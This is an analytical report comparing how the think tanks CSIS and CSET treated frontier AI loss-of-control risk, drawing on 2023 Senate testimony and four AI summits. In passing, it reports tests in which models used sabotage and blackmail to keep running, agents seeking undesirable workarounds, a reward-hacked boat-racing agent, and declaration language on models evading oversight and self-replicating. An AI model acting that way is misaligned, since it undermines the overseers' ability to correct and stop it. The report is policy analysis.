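# How CSIS and CSET Responded to Frontier AI Safety After 2023

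## The two centers and the meaning of loss of control

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) are research centers in Washington that advise the US government on security and technology. Officials and journalists use both centers' work on competition with China, especially in computer chips and artificial intelligence. In 2023, governments also began to address the dangers posed by the most capable AI models, and scholars at both centers published and testified on the subject, including in the Senate that September.

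One of those dangers, loss of control, fits poorly with the centers' usual work. Researchers use the term for an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes and that the developer cannot stop. National security analysts have long studied hostile states and terrorists, and an AI model that helps them build a weapon is a new tool for a familiar enemy. Loss of control has no enemy behind it. The centers could study it as a separate problem, treat it as a branch of misuse, or judge it mainly by its effect on the US position against China.

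### CSIS and its Wadhwani AI Center

CSIS is the older and larger institution. Admiral Arleigh Burke and David Abshire founded it at Georgetown University in 1962, and it became independent in 1987. CSIS says it has more than 275 full-time staff, who cover defense, geopolitics, economic security and technology, and global development. General Joseph Dunford became chief executive in 2026, succeeding John Hamre, who had run it since 2000. Its usual readers work in Congress, the executive branch and the press. CSIS counts among its successes a 1985 panel that led to the Goldwater-Nichols reform of the Defense Department, and a series of wargames in 2022 and 2023 on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

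Its present AI work dates from April 2022, when CSIS (2022) hired Gregory Allen to direct an AI Governance Project. Allen had been director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. On April 3, 2023, CSIS (2023) opened the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies, now the Wadhwani AI Center, with Allen as founding director and a $5 million commitment from Romesh Wadhwani, a software entrepreneur who sits on the CSIS board. According to the announcement, the center would help officials understand fast-moving technologies "and their impacts on U.S. national security". Its staff produce reports, short commentaries, question-and-answer briefs, public events and a podcast. The events can draw senior politicians, such as Senator Chuck Schumer, who launched his framework for AI legislation at CSIS in June 2023.

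CSIS's donors of $250,000 or more in the year to September 2025 included the governments of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, according to its *U.S. and Allied/Partner Government* list. Corporate donors in the same band included Amazon, the chip designer Qualcomm and the arms makers Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and RTX, according to its *Corporations* list. Several of these donors have a direct interest in AI policy. The lists cover the whole institution and give bands instead of exact sums, so they cannot show who paid for a particular paper on AI. That information should be in the paper itself, since CSIS promises in its *Financial Information* to disclose project support on each publication.

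Leadership of CSIS's AI work has changed since 2023. In November 2025 CSIS (2025) named Aalok Mehta director of the Wadhwani center. Mehta had led responsible AI policy at Google, had run policy operations at OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT, and holds a doctorate for work on US–China AI competition. CSIS gave him three priorities: competing across the whole AI industry from data centers to applications, managing AI's economic effects, and "governing AI responsibly amid intensifying global competition". Allen stayed on for a time as a senior adviser, then announced his departure on the center's podcast in April 2026 and handed the program to Mehta (CSIS, *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*). Michael Frank, who wrote the center's July 2023 commentary *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, has also left. The Wilson Center's *Michael Frank* page lists him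 as a former CSIS senior fellow and describes his current work as the geopolitics of AI. Any change of emphasis in CSIS writing between 2023 and 2026 may partly reflect a change of writers.

### CSET

CSET exists because a funder was worried about AI risk. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $55 million over five years for Georgetown to launch CSET, and filed the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency, led the center. His founding team included Dewey Murdick, a data scientist who had worked at the Department of Homeland Security; William Hannas, formerly the CIA's lead open-source analyst of Chinese science and technology; and Helen Toner, who came from Open Philanthropy and had studied the Chinese AI sector in Beijing.

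In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy, which funded CSET, argued that people who make national security policy often care too much about technological superiority. Drawing on *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig, it distinguished superiority from security because being ahead does not prevent accidents or "emergent effects" such as an arms race. It added that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make the gravest AI risks much worse, and that officials would handle those risks better with good advice. It also worried that its grant might bring on regulation too early, because CSET would draw attention to AI and security.

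CSET began with a funder who regarded Washington's competitive mindset as part of the problem, and the 2023 CSIS announcement contains nothing comparable. But a funder's motive is weak evidence of what researchers go on to write, and "accidents" is a broader term than loss of control. A self-driving car crash is an accident, for example, but engineers can recall the car.

Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million that August, bringing its three awards to about $102 million. It had written on its original grant page that it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left. Murdick had replaced him by the time CSET announced that its total funding for 2019 to 2025 would exceed $100 million. The center then had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* page describes another early grant,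 $2 million in November 2019 for a program on AI and cybersecurity. Accident risk in cyber operations was one of the program's four opening subjects.

CSET's donor list had changed by 2025. Its annual report for that year (CSET, 2026) names Google's charitable arm and an individual donor, Craig Falls, as the donors of $1 million or more. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, and the Hewlett and Smith Richardson foundations each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. The chipmaker Nvidia and Danzig gave small sums. Open Philanthropy is not on the list, but the list covers only gifts made during 2025, so it does not show whether CSET still had money left from the earlier grants.

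CSET has seven teams, which cover military applications, cybersecurity, biotechnology, data, governance, workforce, and China's technology programs. They write reports, build public data tools such as a map of world science and a guide to the chip supply chain, brief officials, testify, and hold closed workshops. Former staff have moved to the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress, and official bodies including the White House have cited CSET research. For 2026 the center set four priorities: the US and Chinese technology sectors, the use of AI in national security missions, a new project on scientific data, and "the security and governance implications of progress at the frontier of AI".

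Toner now runs CSET. She took over from Murdick as interim executive director on September 2, 2025, and still had the interim title when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on April 22, 2026, according to a press release by CSET (2026). By August 2026, CSET's staff page, *Helen Toner*, no longer included the word "interim". She is also a former member of OpenAI's board, so both centers' AI work is now led by someone with inside experience of OpenAI. The two directors spoke publicly in August 2026, when Toner was a guest on Mehta's podcast.

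### How to read what the centers publish

Authors at both centers sign their work. CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center* page lists commentaries, reports and podcast episodes under their creators' names. CSET describes its research as independent of the views of governments, funders and ideologies, and Murdick said as director that experts shaped its agenda. On taking over, Toner promised in an interview with CSET (2025) to maintain a "culture of intellectual openness".

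A single paper is therefore evidence of what a center chose to support with its editing, name and access to officials. It does not bind the author's colleagues, who may disagree with it. Annual reports, lists of priorities and directors' statements come closer to an institutional position. Staff at both centers also brief officials in private, so a risk missing from their published work may still have come up in those meetings.

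### Frontier AI, misuse and loss of control

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which set the scope of that year's summit at Bletchley Park, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The definition changes as models improve, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one by 2026. The government also included some narrow systems, built for one purpose, that might have dangerous abilities.

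It then named two categories of risk for the summit. One, misuse, is harm done by a person or state that uses an AI system as a tool. The British examples were biological and cyber attacks, the development of dangerous technologies and interference with critical systems. In 2025, for example, Chinese hackers used tools made by the AI company Anthropic to run what CSET's annual report called the first reported hacking campaign orchestrated by AI.

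The government described loss of control in one vague line, about risks from advanced systems "that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions", and gave no example. A fuller definition is the risk that AI systems act against their developers' or users' intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Both conditions must hold, so if a model behaves badly but its operators promptly switch it off, that is an incident but not a loss of control.

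The events of September 2026 show the beginnings of such a case. OpenAI delayed its latest model and paused its testing and training after reports that AI agents, systems that take actions over many steps with limited supervision, had behaved in unexpected ways. Toner explained in a radio interview, WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), that companies deliberately build these agents to persist, and that an agent that meets an obstacle may try "creative and undesirable workarounds". OpenAI was still able to call a halt, which nobody could do in a full loss of control.

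The usual explanation for why a system would act this way is misalignment, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Loss of control concerns the relation between a system and the people responsible for it. In June 2025 HuffPost, in an article on which Toner commented, reported tests in which advanced models resorted to sabotage and blackmail to keep themselves running. These tests showed misalignment without loss of control, because the testers had staged the situation and could end it.

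An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. To measure capability, researchers might give a model fifty hacking tasks in a sealed environment and count how many it completes. To measure tendency, they might give it an assignment it can finish only by breaking a rule and see whether it breaks the rule. The British scope paper mentioned evaluating capabilities as a subject for joint research but did not mention tendencies.

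That difference underlies a dispute over whether loss of control needs separate treatment. A security analyst can reasonably argue that it does not, because both risks stem from dangerous abilities. On this view, a government that tests for those abilities and guards the strongest models has dealt with both, without having to settle speculative questions about machines' goals. Some measures, such as protecting models from theft and reporting serious incidents, do serve both purposes.

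The argument fails in cases where misuse and loss of control need different remedies, and an analyst who treats them as one risk will tend to miss those cases. Screening customers and refusing dangerous requests are sound defenses against misuse, but they do nothing about a model that a company uses only internally. Competition with China also affects the two risks differently. A US lead may protect against a hostile state's misuse of AI, but it increases the danger of loss of control if a company gains that lead by cutting short its own testing.

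### Five tests of standing

Loss of control has standing at a center to the degree that it has a place of its own in the center's work. This report uses five tests, devised for this comparison and not taken from either center, to make judgments of standing easier to check.

1. Authors name the risk apart from misuse. A passing reference to "AI safety" or "catastrophic risk" is too little, since either phrase can cover a terrorist with a chatbot. The writer has to say that the system itself might act against its developers' intentions. This costs a writer only a sentence, so passing it alone means little.

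2. The risk gets research of its own: a paper, workshop or series whose main question is how AI systems escape human direction and what could prevent it. A paragraph in a report on chip exports does not count.

3. It leads to a recommendation that misuse alone would not justify. Advice to secure models against theft fails, because fear of Chinese spies is reason enough for it. Advice that companies test whether a model evades shutdown, or that they report on systems they use only internally, would pass. This is the most telling test, because it shows whether the risk changed anyone's conclusion.

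4. It has staff and money. A named post, team or grant would show this, and so would a stated priority with people assigned to it. The published accounts of both centers are too coarse to trace spending on one subject, so most of the evidence has to come from job titles and programs.

5. It survives the change of US administration in 2025. Donald Trump's government took office that January, and during the year the federal AI safety institute, which tested advanced models, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Researchers who write for officials have good reason to adopt the words that officials use. The telling period runs from early 2025 to the middle of 2026, before AI agents began to cause public incidents. After that, almost anyone who worked on AI policy had cause to write about control.

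## What both centers told the Senate in September 2023

On the afternoon of September 19, 2023, six weeks before the Bletchley Park summit, Allen of CSIS and Murdick of CSET testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. The third witness was Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, another research organization that advises the US government. All three answered the same senators, so the hearing is a fair place to start comparing them.

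According to the official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Advanced Technology* (2023), Senator Maggie Hassan, who chaired the hearing, gave AI that helps terrorists with unconventional weapons as her example of a catastrophic risk. She also wanted AI that "cannot easily behave in unexpected ways that would harm the public", which gave the witnesses an opening to discuss AI that goes wrong without anyone misusing it.

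### Allen's three threats

Allen based his testimony on the observation that small groups could increasingly afford technologies that once required a government's budget. He called this good news in general, but said high costs had also kept some weapons away from terrorists.

Allen gave three examples. During the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2016, the Islamic State flew more than 300 drone missions in one month, about 100 of them to deliver explosives. The drones typically cost $650. The American bioweapons program of the Second World War employed about 4,000 people, but in the 1990s the Japanese terrorist group Aum Shinrikyo completed many of the same steps with a handful of trained staff. Its biological attacks failed, but gene editing has since made the work easier. The third example was forged media. A fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian forces to surrender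 was clumsy, but Allen expected the forgers to improve.

All three threats are misuse, because each needs a hostile person. AI is central only to the forged media. Allen's prepared statement, *Advanced Technology*, has one sentence on accidents, which says without an example that AI can also cause "unintentional harm through technical or managerial failures".

He did recommend general rules for the most capable models. He argued that existing regulators can handle AI in a bank's lending or an aircraft's controls, but that none of them covers a model that offers both medical advice and military strategy. He proposed licenses for the most advanced models, and a rule that cloud companies verify the identity of customers who develop or use such models on their computers. But he did not say what a developer would have to prove to get a license. Officials could check whether a model resists correction,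 or only whether it helps people make pathogens, so the proposal is too vague to count as a response to loss of control.

On chips, he asked Congress for $44.6 million a year for the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls: $25 million for better data systems, $18.4 million for 48 enforcement positions and $1.2 million for classified office space. He wrote that analysts there often worked with Google searches and Excel while Chinese and Russian buyers evaded the rules.

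Senator Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said the testimony had reinforced his fears, and Allen tried to reassure him by comparing AI to electricity. Allen said that a candle is more likely than a light bulb to burn down a building, but that early electricity was a "safety disaster" that started fires and killed workers. He said companies and government agencies had made electricity safe through deliberate effort and could do the same for AI, which was neither inherently safe nor inherently dangerous.

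This is a good argument for regulation, and it fits ordinary accidents well, but it fits loss of control badly. Engineers could study each electrical fire and make the next house safer, whereas people might not be able to reverse a serious loss of control. An AI system might also try to get around its safeguards, which electricity does not do.

Allen went further in his closing remarks, arguing that regulators should plan for AI systems far more capable than those of 2023. Computers double in speed about every two years, he said, so they would be about a thousand times faster in twenty years, and AI had been improving more quickly than that. He thought a new federal agency, or a new office inside an existing one, was worth considering, and he had just hired staff to draft a detailed proposal. He also wanted arrangements that would survive a failure of diplomacy, because the Chinese military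 had refused every request for talks on military AI risk while he worked at the Pentagon. His premise about rapid improvement is compatible with concern about loss of control, but he did not say whether he expected the danger to come from the systems or from their users.

### Murdick on superintelligence

Murdick asked senators to rank AI threats by who was behind them, how severe they were and how much time remained to prepare. He put crime, phishing and disinformation first because AI was already changing them. He described superintelligent systems as theoretically able to operate in the digital and physical worlds "with some kind of agency", but said that they did not exist and that nobody really knew how to build them. He said the government still needed research and monitoring to learn when that might change.

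Romney asked how much time the country had. Murdick replied that in some cases it had none, because each day without reports on AI harms meant lost information. But he said "I think we got some time there" about "things like Skynet", the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He added that he was not trying to minimize the threat and that clear steps should begin long before it arrived.

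In his more measured prepared statement, Murdick (2023) wrote that threats from superintelligence were "more nebulous" than current ones, often because researchers did not yet understand the technology's potential or limits. He discussed quantum computers in the same passage, since their ability to break modern encryption might be decades away. But he treated that threat differently, urging the government to keep moving its secrets to stronger encryption immediately. He told senators this was an extremely high priority even if the work took twenty years.

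The difference is defensible, since cryptographers had a clear path to codes that resist quantum computers and nobody had an equivalent for superintelligence. But the lack of a remedy is a reason to begin the research sooner. Murdick partly accepted this. When Hassan asked about AI that might behave in unintended ways while managing critical infrastructure, he agreed that research on fundamentally safe AI deserved sustained federal money. He was more doubtful about her idea of chips that would refuse to run dangerous systems, because he knew of no clear way to build them.

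The rest of that answer depended on Murdick's forecast that most AI in the next period would work with a person and respond to their prompts, without the agency seen in films, though he warned that forecasting was hard. He suggested licensing people to use certain models, much as states license drivers, so that they would know when to believe a system. Such a license helps when a person reads each answer, but it helps much less when an AI agent takes many steps between human checks.

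### Alstott's oversight of chips, training and release

Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, proposed a more concrete scheme, with oversight when developers acquire the thousands of advanced chips needed to train a powerful model, when they train it, and when they release it. Owners of computing clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips would report the clusters to the government, secure them and check who was using them for very large jobs. Companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, several times the largest effort until then, would have to protect those models from theft.

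Independent assessors would also examine those models before training, at intervals during it, and before release. Officials could hold back a model that failed. Alstott compared this to the federal review of rocket launches, in which regulators approve a launch only if the rocket points away from people's houses.

Alstott's main reason for wanting controls on models was the risk of biological misuse. He said existing models could help non-state actors with attacks that cause pandemics. Murdick thought the information was already easy to find and that chatbots only made it more convenient to get, so he preferred requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Alstott wanted both the screening and the controls.

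RAND's witness was therefore not purely an advocate on loss of control either, but parts of his plan would help with it. Assessments during training would examine a model before any customer used it. He also wanted assessors to ask whether "the AI or its proliferation" posed a threat, which could include danger from the model itself. Asked what research would make AI safer, he named interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it reaches a decision. He warned that such techniques would fail over the long term unless they kept pace with the models' growing power.

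Alstott noted that his testimony built on earlier testimony by Matheny, CSET's first director, who by then was RAND's president. The most developed plan for overseeing frontier models at the hearing therefore drew on Matheny's work, while Murdick, his successor at CSET, recommended smaller steps. One hearing is not enough evidence that CSET's views changed when Matheny left, and Murdick gave his own reasons for going slowly. He said that new agencies make mistakes when Congress gives them too much money at once, and that complex systems work only when they grow out of simple ones.

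### Jensen at the Intelligence Committee

CSIS had a second witness in the Senate that day, Benjamin Jensen, who directed its Futures Lab and taught at the Marine Corps University. He appeared before the Intelligence Committee. In *Addressing the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Jensen (2023) mainly asked whether the United States had the people, bureaucracy and data to use AI well. He said that analysts without training in statistics could not explain why they disagreed with a model, and that an enemy could corrupt the data until every model mistook a school bus for a missile launcher. He wanted the military and the intelligence agencies to train their staff, experiment more and share data.

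Jensen came closest to discussing loss of control when he imagined a Cuban Missile Crisis in 2030, in which both sides use AI to read images, manage supplies and guess at the enemy's intentions. He feared that AI would hurry leaders who ought to slow down. He told senators that he had tested such a crisis in tabletop exercises for a Pentagon agency, and pointed out that the red phone between Washington and Moscow was really a text machine, which forced each side to deliberate. This is a serious concern about human control of a crisis rather than of AI, since officials could stumble into a war even if every model in the scenario worked as its designers intended.

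Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gave the example of misalignment. He described an OpenAI system trained by trial and reward to steer a boat through a race course (Hendrix, 2023, in *Transcript*). The programmers had specified the reward badly, and the system learned that crashing the boat was the fastest way to collect points. Senator Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, called this "only one step away from HAL", the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He asked whether the government should trust companies to test their own models.

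Ding said no, because everyone involved with the boat had been trying to do the right thing. He suggested letting outside researchers study models at several points during training. Jensen proposed something like the Food and Drug Administration for AI, which would decide what companies must report and then inspect and certify their products. He thought it would take at least a generation to get the balance right. Such an agency could have caught a misbehaving system like the boat, but Jensen argued for it because, he said, AI assistants would soon handle most of people's digital lives. He did not address Warner's worry about HAL.

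### What the centers had published before

Before the hearing, CSET had published work on AI failures that involve no malice. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) argued that machine learning is powerful but fragile, so even advanced tools can fail unpredictably and cripple the cars, power plants, hospitals or weapons that depend on them. In one of their scenarios, a missile defense system mistakes glare for a series of launches and fires interceptors. Chinese radar detects the interceptors, and commanders who believe they are under attack order a retaliatory strike.

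The system in that story has no goal of its own. It does its assigned job badly, which is an accident rather than misalignment. But as in loss of control, the machines act faster than anyone can correct them. The scenario is also closer to Hassan's question about infrastructure than the film villain Murdick mentioned to Romney.

Murdick's call for incident reporting also followed earlier CSET work. In July 2023, *Adding Structure to AI Harm* had described real-world harms from AI as widespread and recommended tracking and analyzing them. In separate testimony, described in CSET's *Countering China's Technological Development Strategy*, Murdick warned senators that Chinese gains in AI, semiconductors or gene editing would affect global security. At the September hearing, however, he doubted that large language models mattered much to competition with China. He reasoned that the Chinese Communist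 Party would not want unpredictable systems that might discuss Tiananmen Square, and would put more effort into surveillance.

CSIS's AI center was five months old, and export controls were prominent in its early work. Ten days after it opened, Allen testified on them to a congressional commission on China (*China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, 2023) and described his team's subject as "the intersection of technology and geopolitics". Frank's July commentary for CSIS had put existential risk, the possibility of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, in its title, but neither Allen nor Jensen used the term before the Senate two months later.

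### Common ground or postponement

Murdick told the subcommittee that advocates who speak of harms people can already observe and those who fear existential risks needed to find common ground, because the response to immediate threats would shape the response to later ones. He made this point in his spoken testimony but not in his prepared statement. The closest point there is a warning that a low priority today can become a high one within months.

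The practical case for his approach is that Congress had no system for reporting AI incidents and few skilled auditors, and would need both whichever group proved right. People who disagreed about superintelligence could still vote for these measures. An auditor who learns to examine a sentencing algorithm may later be able to examine a frontier model.

But dealing with present harms prepares a government only for later dangers that resemble them. Incident reports require someone to notice a failure and survive to describe it. Murdick also tied the long-term danger to superintelligence, which made that danger easy to defer. Loss of control does not require superintelligence, and operators might lose control of an AI that manages a power grid well before superintelligence exists.

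On balance, Murdick proposed monitoring the risk and postponing most of the work specific to it. Unlike Allen and Jensen, he distinguished it from misuse. But his monitoring plan covered research capabilities, foreign funding, new applications, talent and supply chains, which would not show officials whether a model had begun to evade its instructions. When Hassan asked about quantum sensors, he suggested that analysts map the stages of research and state which new capability each stage would make possible. He offered no such map for superintelligent AI, so officials would not have known which development should prompt them to begin the postponed work.

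## Commentary on the AI summits since Bletchley Park

Governments held four large AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, at Bletchley Park in England, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Bletchley had a dedicated session on loss of control, but by Paris the topic had moved to unofficial side events. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another research organization, described the series as shifting from the existential risks of frontier AI to its real-world impact.

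CSIS published or hosted something on all four summits, but searches found no CSET commentary on any of them. This is weak evidence about CSET's views, since its staff may have advised officials privately and could write about loss of control without writing about summits.

### What governments agreed at Bletchley Park

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration attributed the substantial risks of frontier AI to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories wrote that the harm could be catastrophic whether or not it was intended, and they encouraged developers to be open about their plans to prevent misuse and control problems. The declaration thus gave loss of control the same prominence as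 misuse, although the signatories were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, where misuse is the better-known risk.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired a roundtable on loss of control. According to the summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), participants considered current systems "relatively easily controlled" because the systems needed human prompting, usually failed at long plans and could do little in the real world. But they expected future models to improve in all these respects. They did not know whether anyone could ever build a system that substantially evaded human oversight, and they lacked the evidence to rule out an existential threat from one.

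Participants also considered "greater restrictions upon, or potentially even a pause in" some frontier development while safety research continued. They added that this would work only if governments could stop bad actors from getting around it. Britain published the summary as the summit's host, not as its own policy, so the passage does not commit any government to the idea.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists further ideas from other sessions for later summits to take up. Some participants wanted governments to presume that certain models were dangerous until developers proved them safe. Some wanted governments to test models early in training, as Alstott had proposed to the Senate six weeks before. Another suggestion was that AI in critical infrastructure should have "an infallible off-switch" to prevent loss of control.

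### Frank's two debriefs for CSIS

Frank, who had written about existential risk in July, reviewed the summit for CSIS in two parts. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, he called it a substantive contribution to global AI governance and sorted its discussions into four subjects: misuse, unexpected capabilities, "rogue AI", and the spread of AI through society. By "rogue AI" he meant advanced systems that act outside human oversight and may develop goals of their own, and he called losing control of frontier AI a prominent example. He thus listed this risk separately from misuse, which Allen and Jensen had not done in the Senate.

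Frank also explained why researchers found the problem hard. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI had written that July that nobody knew how to steer a superintelligent system. The main safety method was reinforcement learning with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Leike and Sutskever doubted that it would work once models surpassed the people rating them. Frank noted that they were still optimistic and aimed to have solutions by 2027.

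Frank's account of the roundtable was less complete. He reported that after a year in which "AI doomsayers" had played a major role in public debate, people now saw current systems as easily controlled and as no existential risk. Both statements are in the official summary, but he left out its next point, that participants could not rule out an existential threat from future systems. He also did not mention restrictions or a pause. A congressional aide who read only the CSIS debrief would have thought that the summit had largely settled the matter.

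The omission matters because the reassurance applied only to the models of 2023. Participants had given reasons for it that could all stop applying as models improved. The agents that led OpenAI to halt work in September 2026 already took many steps with little supervision, so a reader who knew those reasons would have known by then to revise the conclusion.

Frank also discussed superintelligence under unexpected capabilities, writing that the delegates seemed "relatively sanguine" about managing it through testing and greater visibility for public officials. The chairs' summaries only partly support this, since participants in the roundtable on unexpected capabilities warned that sharing evaluation tools "does not mean we are risk-free". Frank did report their distrust of open models, which a developer cannot withdraw after discovering a dangerous ability because anyone can download them.

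He paid more attention to present harms. He contrasted rogue AI, which might never materialize, with the spread of AI through the economy, which he called inevitable. He quoted Vice President Kamala Harris, who asked in London whether a faulty algorithm that throws an elderly man off his health plan was "not existential for him". He described the civil society groups that met at the British Library because they had not been invited to Bletchley. The closest he came to advice in the first debrief was a warning that policymakers were underestimating the skepticism of such groups, and of artists and authors.

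There is a reasonable case for those priorities, since people were already suffering from biased or careless systems and officials had powers they could use to help. But Frank weighed the two risks by how likely they were and said little about whether anyone could repair the damage. A patient can sue an insurer and get back on the plan, whereas loss of control is by definition a failure that people cannot correct.

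Frank turned to remedies in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* but did not discuss loss of control. He described technical safety as protection built into a model so that "no amount of adversarial prompting could enable unsafe output", and compared it to a phone that opens only to its owner's fingerprint. The comparison suits defense against misuse, in which the danger comes from the user. A better lock would not address loss of control, because the danger then comes from the model itself.

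Frank thought such protections were proving hard to build into large language models, so he looked at other forces, borrowing the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's theory that law, technical design, markets and social norms all regulate technology. He reported that many British and American regulators believed they already had the legal powers they needed. Gill Whitehead of Ofcom, the British communications regulator, told an audience in London that the Online Safety Act already covered many uses of AI, including deepfakes and AI-generated search results. Ofcom could impose fines based on a company's worldwide revenue and hold senior managers liable.

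On markets, Frank pointed out that earlier chatbots had produced racist and misogynist text, which made them useless as well as offensive. He argued that ChatGPT had won customers partly because OpenAI had invested heavily in safety, and that people do not pay for technology that does not do what they want. His example of norms was the American insurer UnitedHealth Group. News that it had used algorithms to press staff into ending coverage for seriously ill patients caused a public reaction that damaged its reputation before any court had ruled. Frank expected other health companies to hesitate to do the same.

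These forces work when people outside a company can see the harm. Ofcom can act on a service that the public uses, customers can abandon a chatbot that insults them, and newspapers can embarrass an insurer. None of them can respond to a model that misbehaves inside its developer's network, or to one that behaves well until it has a chance to misbehave. The second debrief is a sound guide to the harms that Frank took most seriously, but contains almost nothing about the risk he described in the first.

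Frank came closest when he discussed a possible move toward smaller, specialized models and noted that older automation, such as an aircraft's autopilot, was easier to interpret than a neural network. Such a move might well make loss of control less likely, but Frank presented it as a possibility and did not ask governments to bring it about.

### Seoul, May 2024

Governments made their clearest statement on loss of control at the second summit. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued it on May 22, 2024, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In the text, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also published, they recognized that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", including by getting around its safeguards, manipulating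 or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval.

The word "propensity" was an advance on the British scope paper for Bletchley, which had covered what models can do but not what they tend to do. Ministers also agreed to work out shared thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless its developer took precautions. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* calls this a first. In a broader declaration signed the day before and published by the UK government, national leaders had called for cooperation on "AI safety, innovation and inclusivity".

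*The AI Seoul Summit*, a question-and-answer brief for CSIS by Allen and research associate Georgia Adamson, mentions that the ministers met but leaves out the description of evading oversight that their governments had just agreed on. Allen and Adamson saw the spread of AI safety institutes, and an agreement that these would cooperate, as the summit's main achievement. That judgment is compatible with concern about loss of control, because somebody has to test for the behavior that worried the ministers.

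Allen and Adamson conceded that critics had a point in saying the new topics had diluted what made Bletchley unusual. French officials had told CSIS that safety would be one of five topics at the next summit, and Allen and Adamson suggested that it might become only part of the governance discussion. This is somewhat at odds with their earlier remark in the same brief that Bletchley had left AI safety "firmly entrenched as a top AI policy concern". Although they foresaw the demotion, they did not recommend that the United States or anyone else try to prevent it.

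### Paris, February 2025

The French hosts renamed the event the AI Action Summit and invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. In the final statement, leaders called for AI that was "human-centric, ethical, safe" and emphasized open models and closing the digital divide. Laura Caroli, then a senior fellow at the Wadhwani center, listed access to AI, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation as the statement's subjects, but not loss of control.

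Caroli's CSIS brief, *France's AI Action Summit*, is the most critical of the center's commentaries on the summits. She wrote that the concept of safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. This is a slight overstatement, since the word "safe" still appeared in a list of desirable qualities, but leaders had dropped the substance. Loss of human control came up at some of the roughly 100 side events, where she found researchers, activists and officials holding what seemed to be "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit".

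She also argued that the abilities of frontier models had grown enormously since Bletchley, "and so have the risks and the need for guardrails", yet leaders preferred to talk about accelerating AI. She reported that many civil society organizations left Paris disappointed. In 2023 Frank had described civil society groups that thought Bletchley paid too much attention to frontier models. The two accounts probably concern different groups, but together they show why the wishes of civil society are a poor guide to how much attention loss of control should get.

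Caroli saw the summit as a sign that AI had become "a source of geopolitical competition" instead of a reason for countries to cooperate. She did not judge it mainly by whether America gained on China, as a writer focused on competition would have. She reported Vice President JD Vance's warning that hasty regulation could kill AI, and noted that he left before the president of the European Commission spoke. The United States refused to sign the final statement, reportedly because the text emphasized multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. Britain also refused, partly because it did not deal with harder questions of national security.

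Caroli's evidence shows that the Paris summit asked little of AI companies. By then, many had kept the frontier safety commitments they signed at Seoul, but none presented its safety framework in Paris, and they used the stage to show new products instead. A host could have fixed this by giving the companies a session to explain their plans, but Caroli did not propose one. She reported that some European officials would rather end the summits and work through the United Nations and other existing bodies, and she closed without recommendations.

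### New Delhi, February 2026

By the fourth summit, the stated purpose was adoption. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy research group IAPS, describes the aim as "demonstrable impact", with an emphasis on inclusive growth. The summit's seven working groups covered human capital, inclusion, trusted AI, resilience, science, access to AI resources and social good. Trusted AI was the closest of these to frontier safety.

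DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit raises India's profile in global AI landscape* (2026) reports that the United States and China were among the 89 signatories of the India summit's final declaration. The consultancy saw the declaration as broad agreement on democratizing AI for economic and social development, and noted that negotiators had renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons". Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) also describes a shift from safety to adoption and development, and interprets the US signature as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation.

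CSIS encouraged this shift more than it resisted it. Its collection of work for the summit, *India's AI Impact Summit*, lists a fellow from its Indian economy program as the contact. The ten items cover subjects such as electricity grids, development aid, AI in poorer countries and competition for influence there. *Avoiding Catastrophe* is about privacy in disaster management, and no title refers to frontier safety or control. Titles are only a rough guide to contents, and these subjects are worthwhile for a country that wants cheaper power and better public services. Still, CSIS presented the collection as its preparation for the summit, and a visitor could not have told from the titles that the summit series began with a focus on catastrophic risk.

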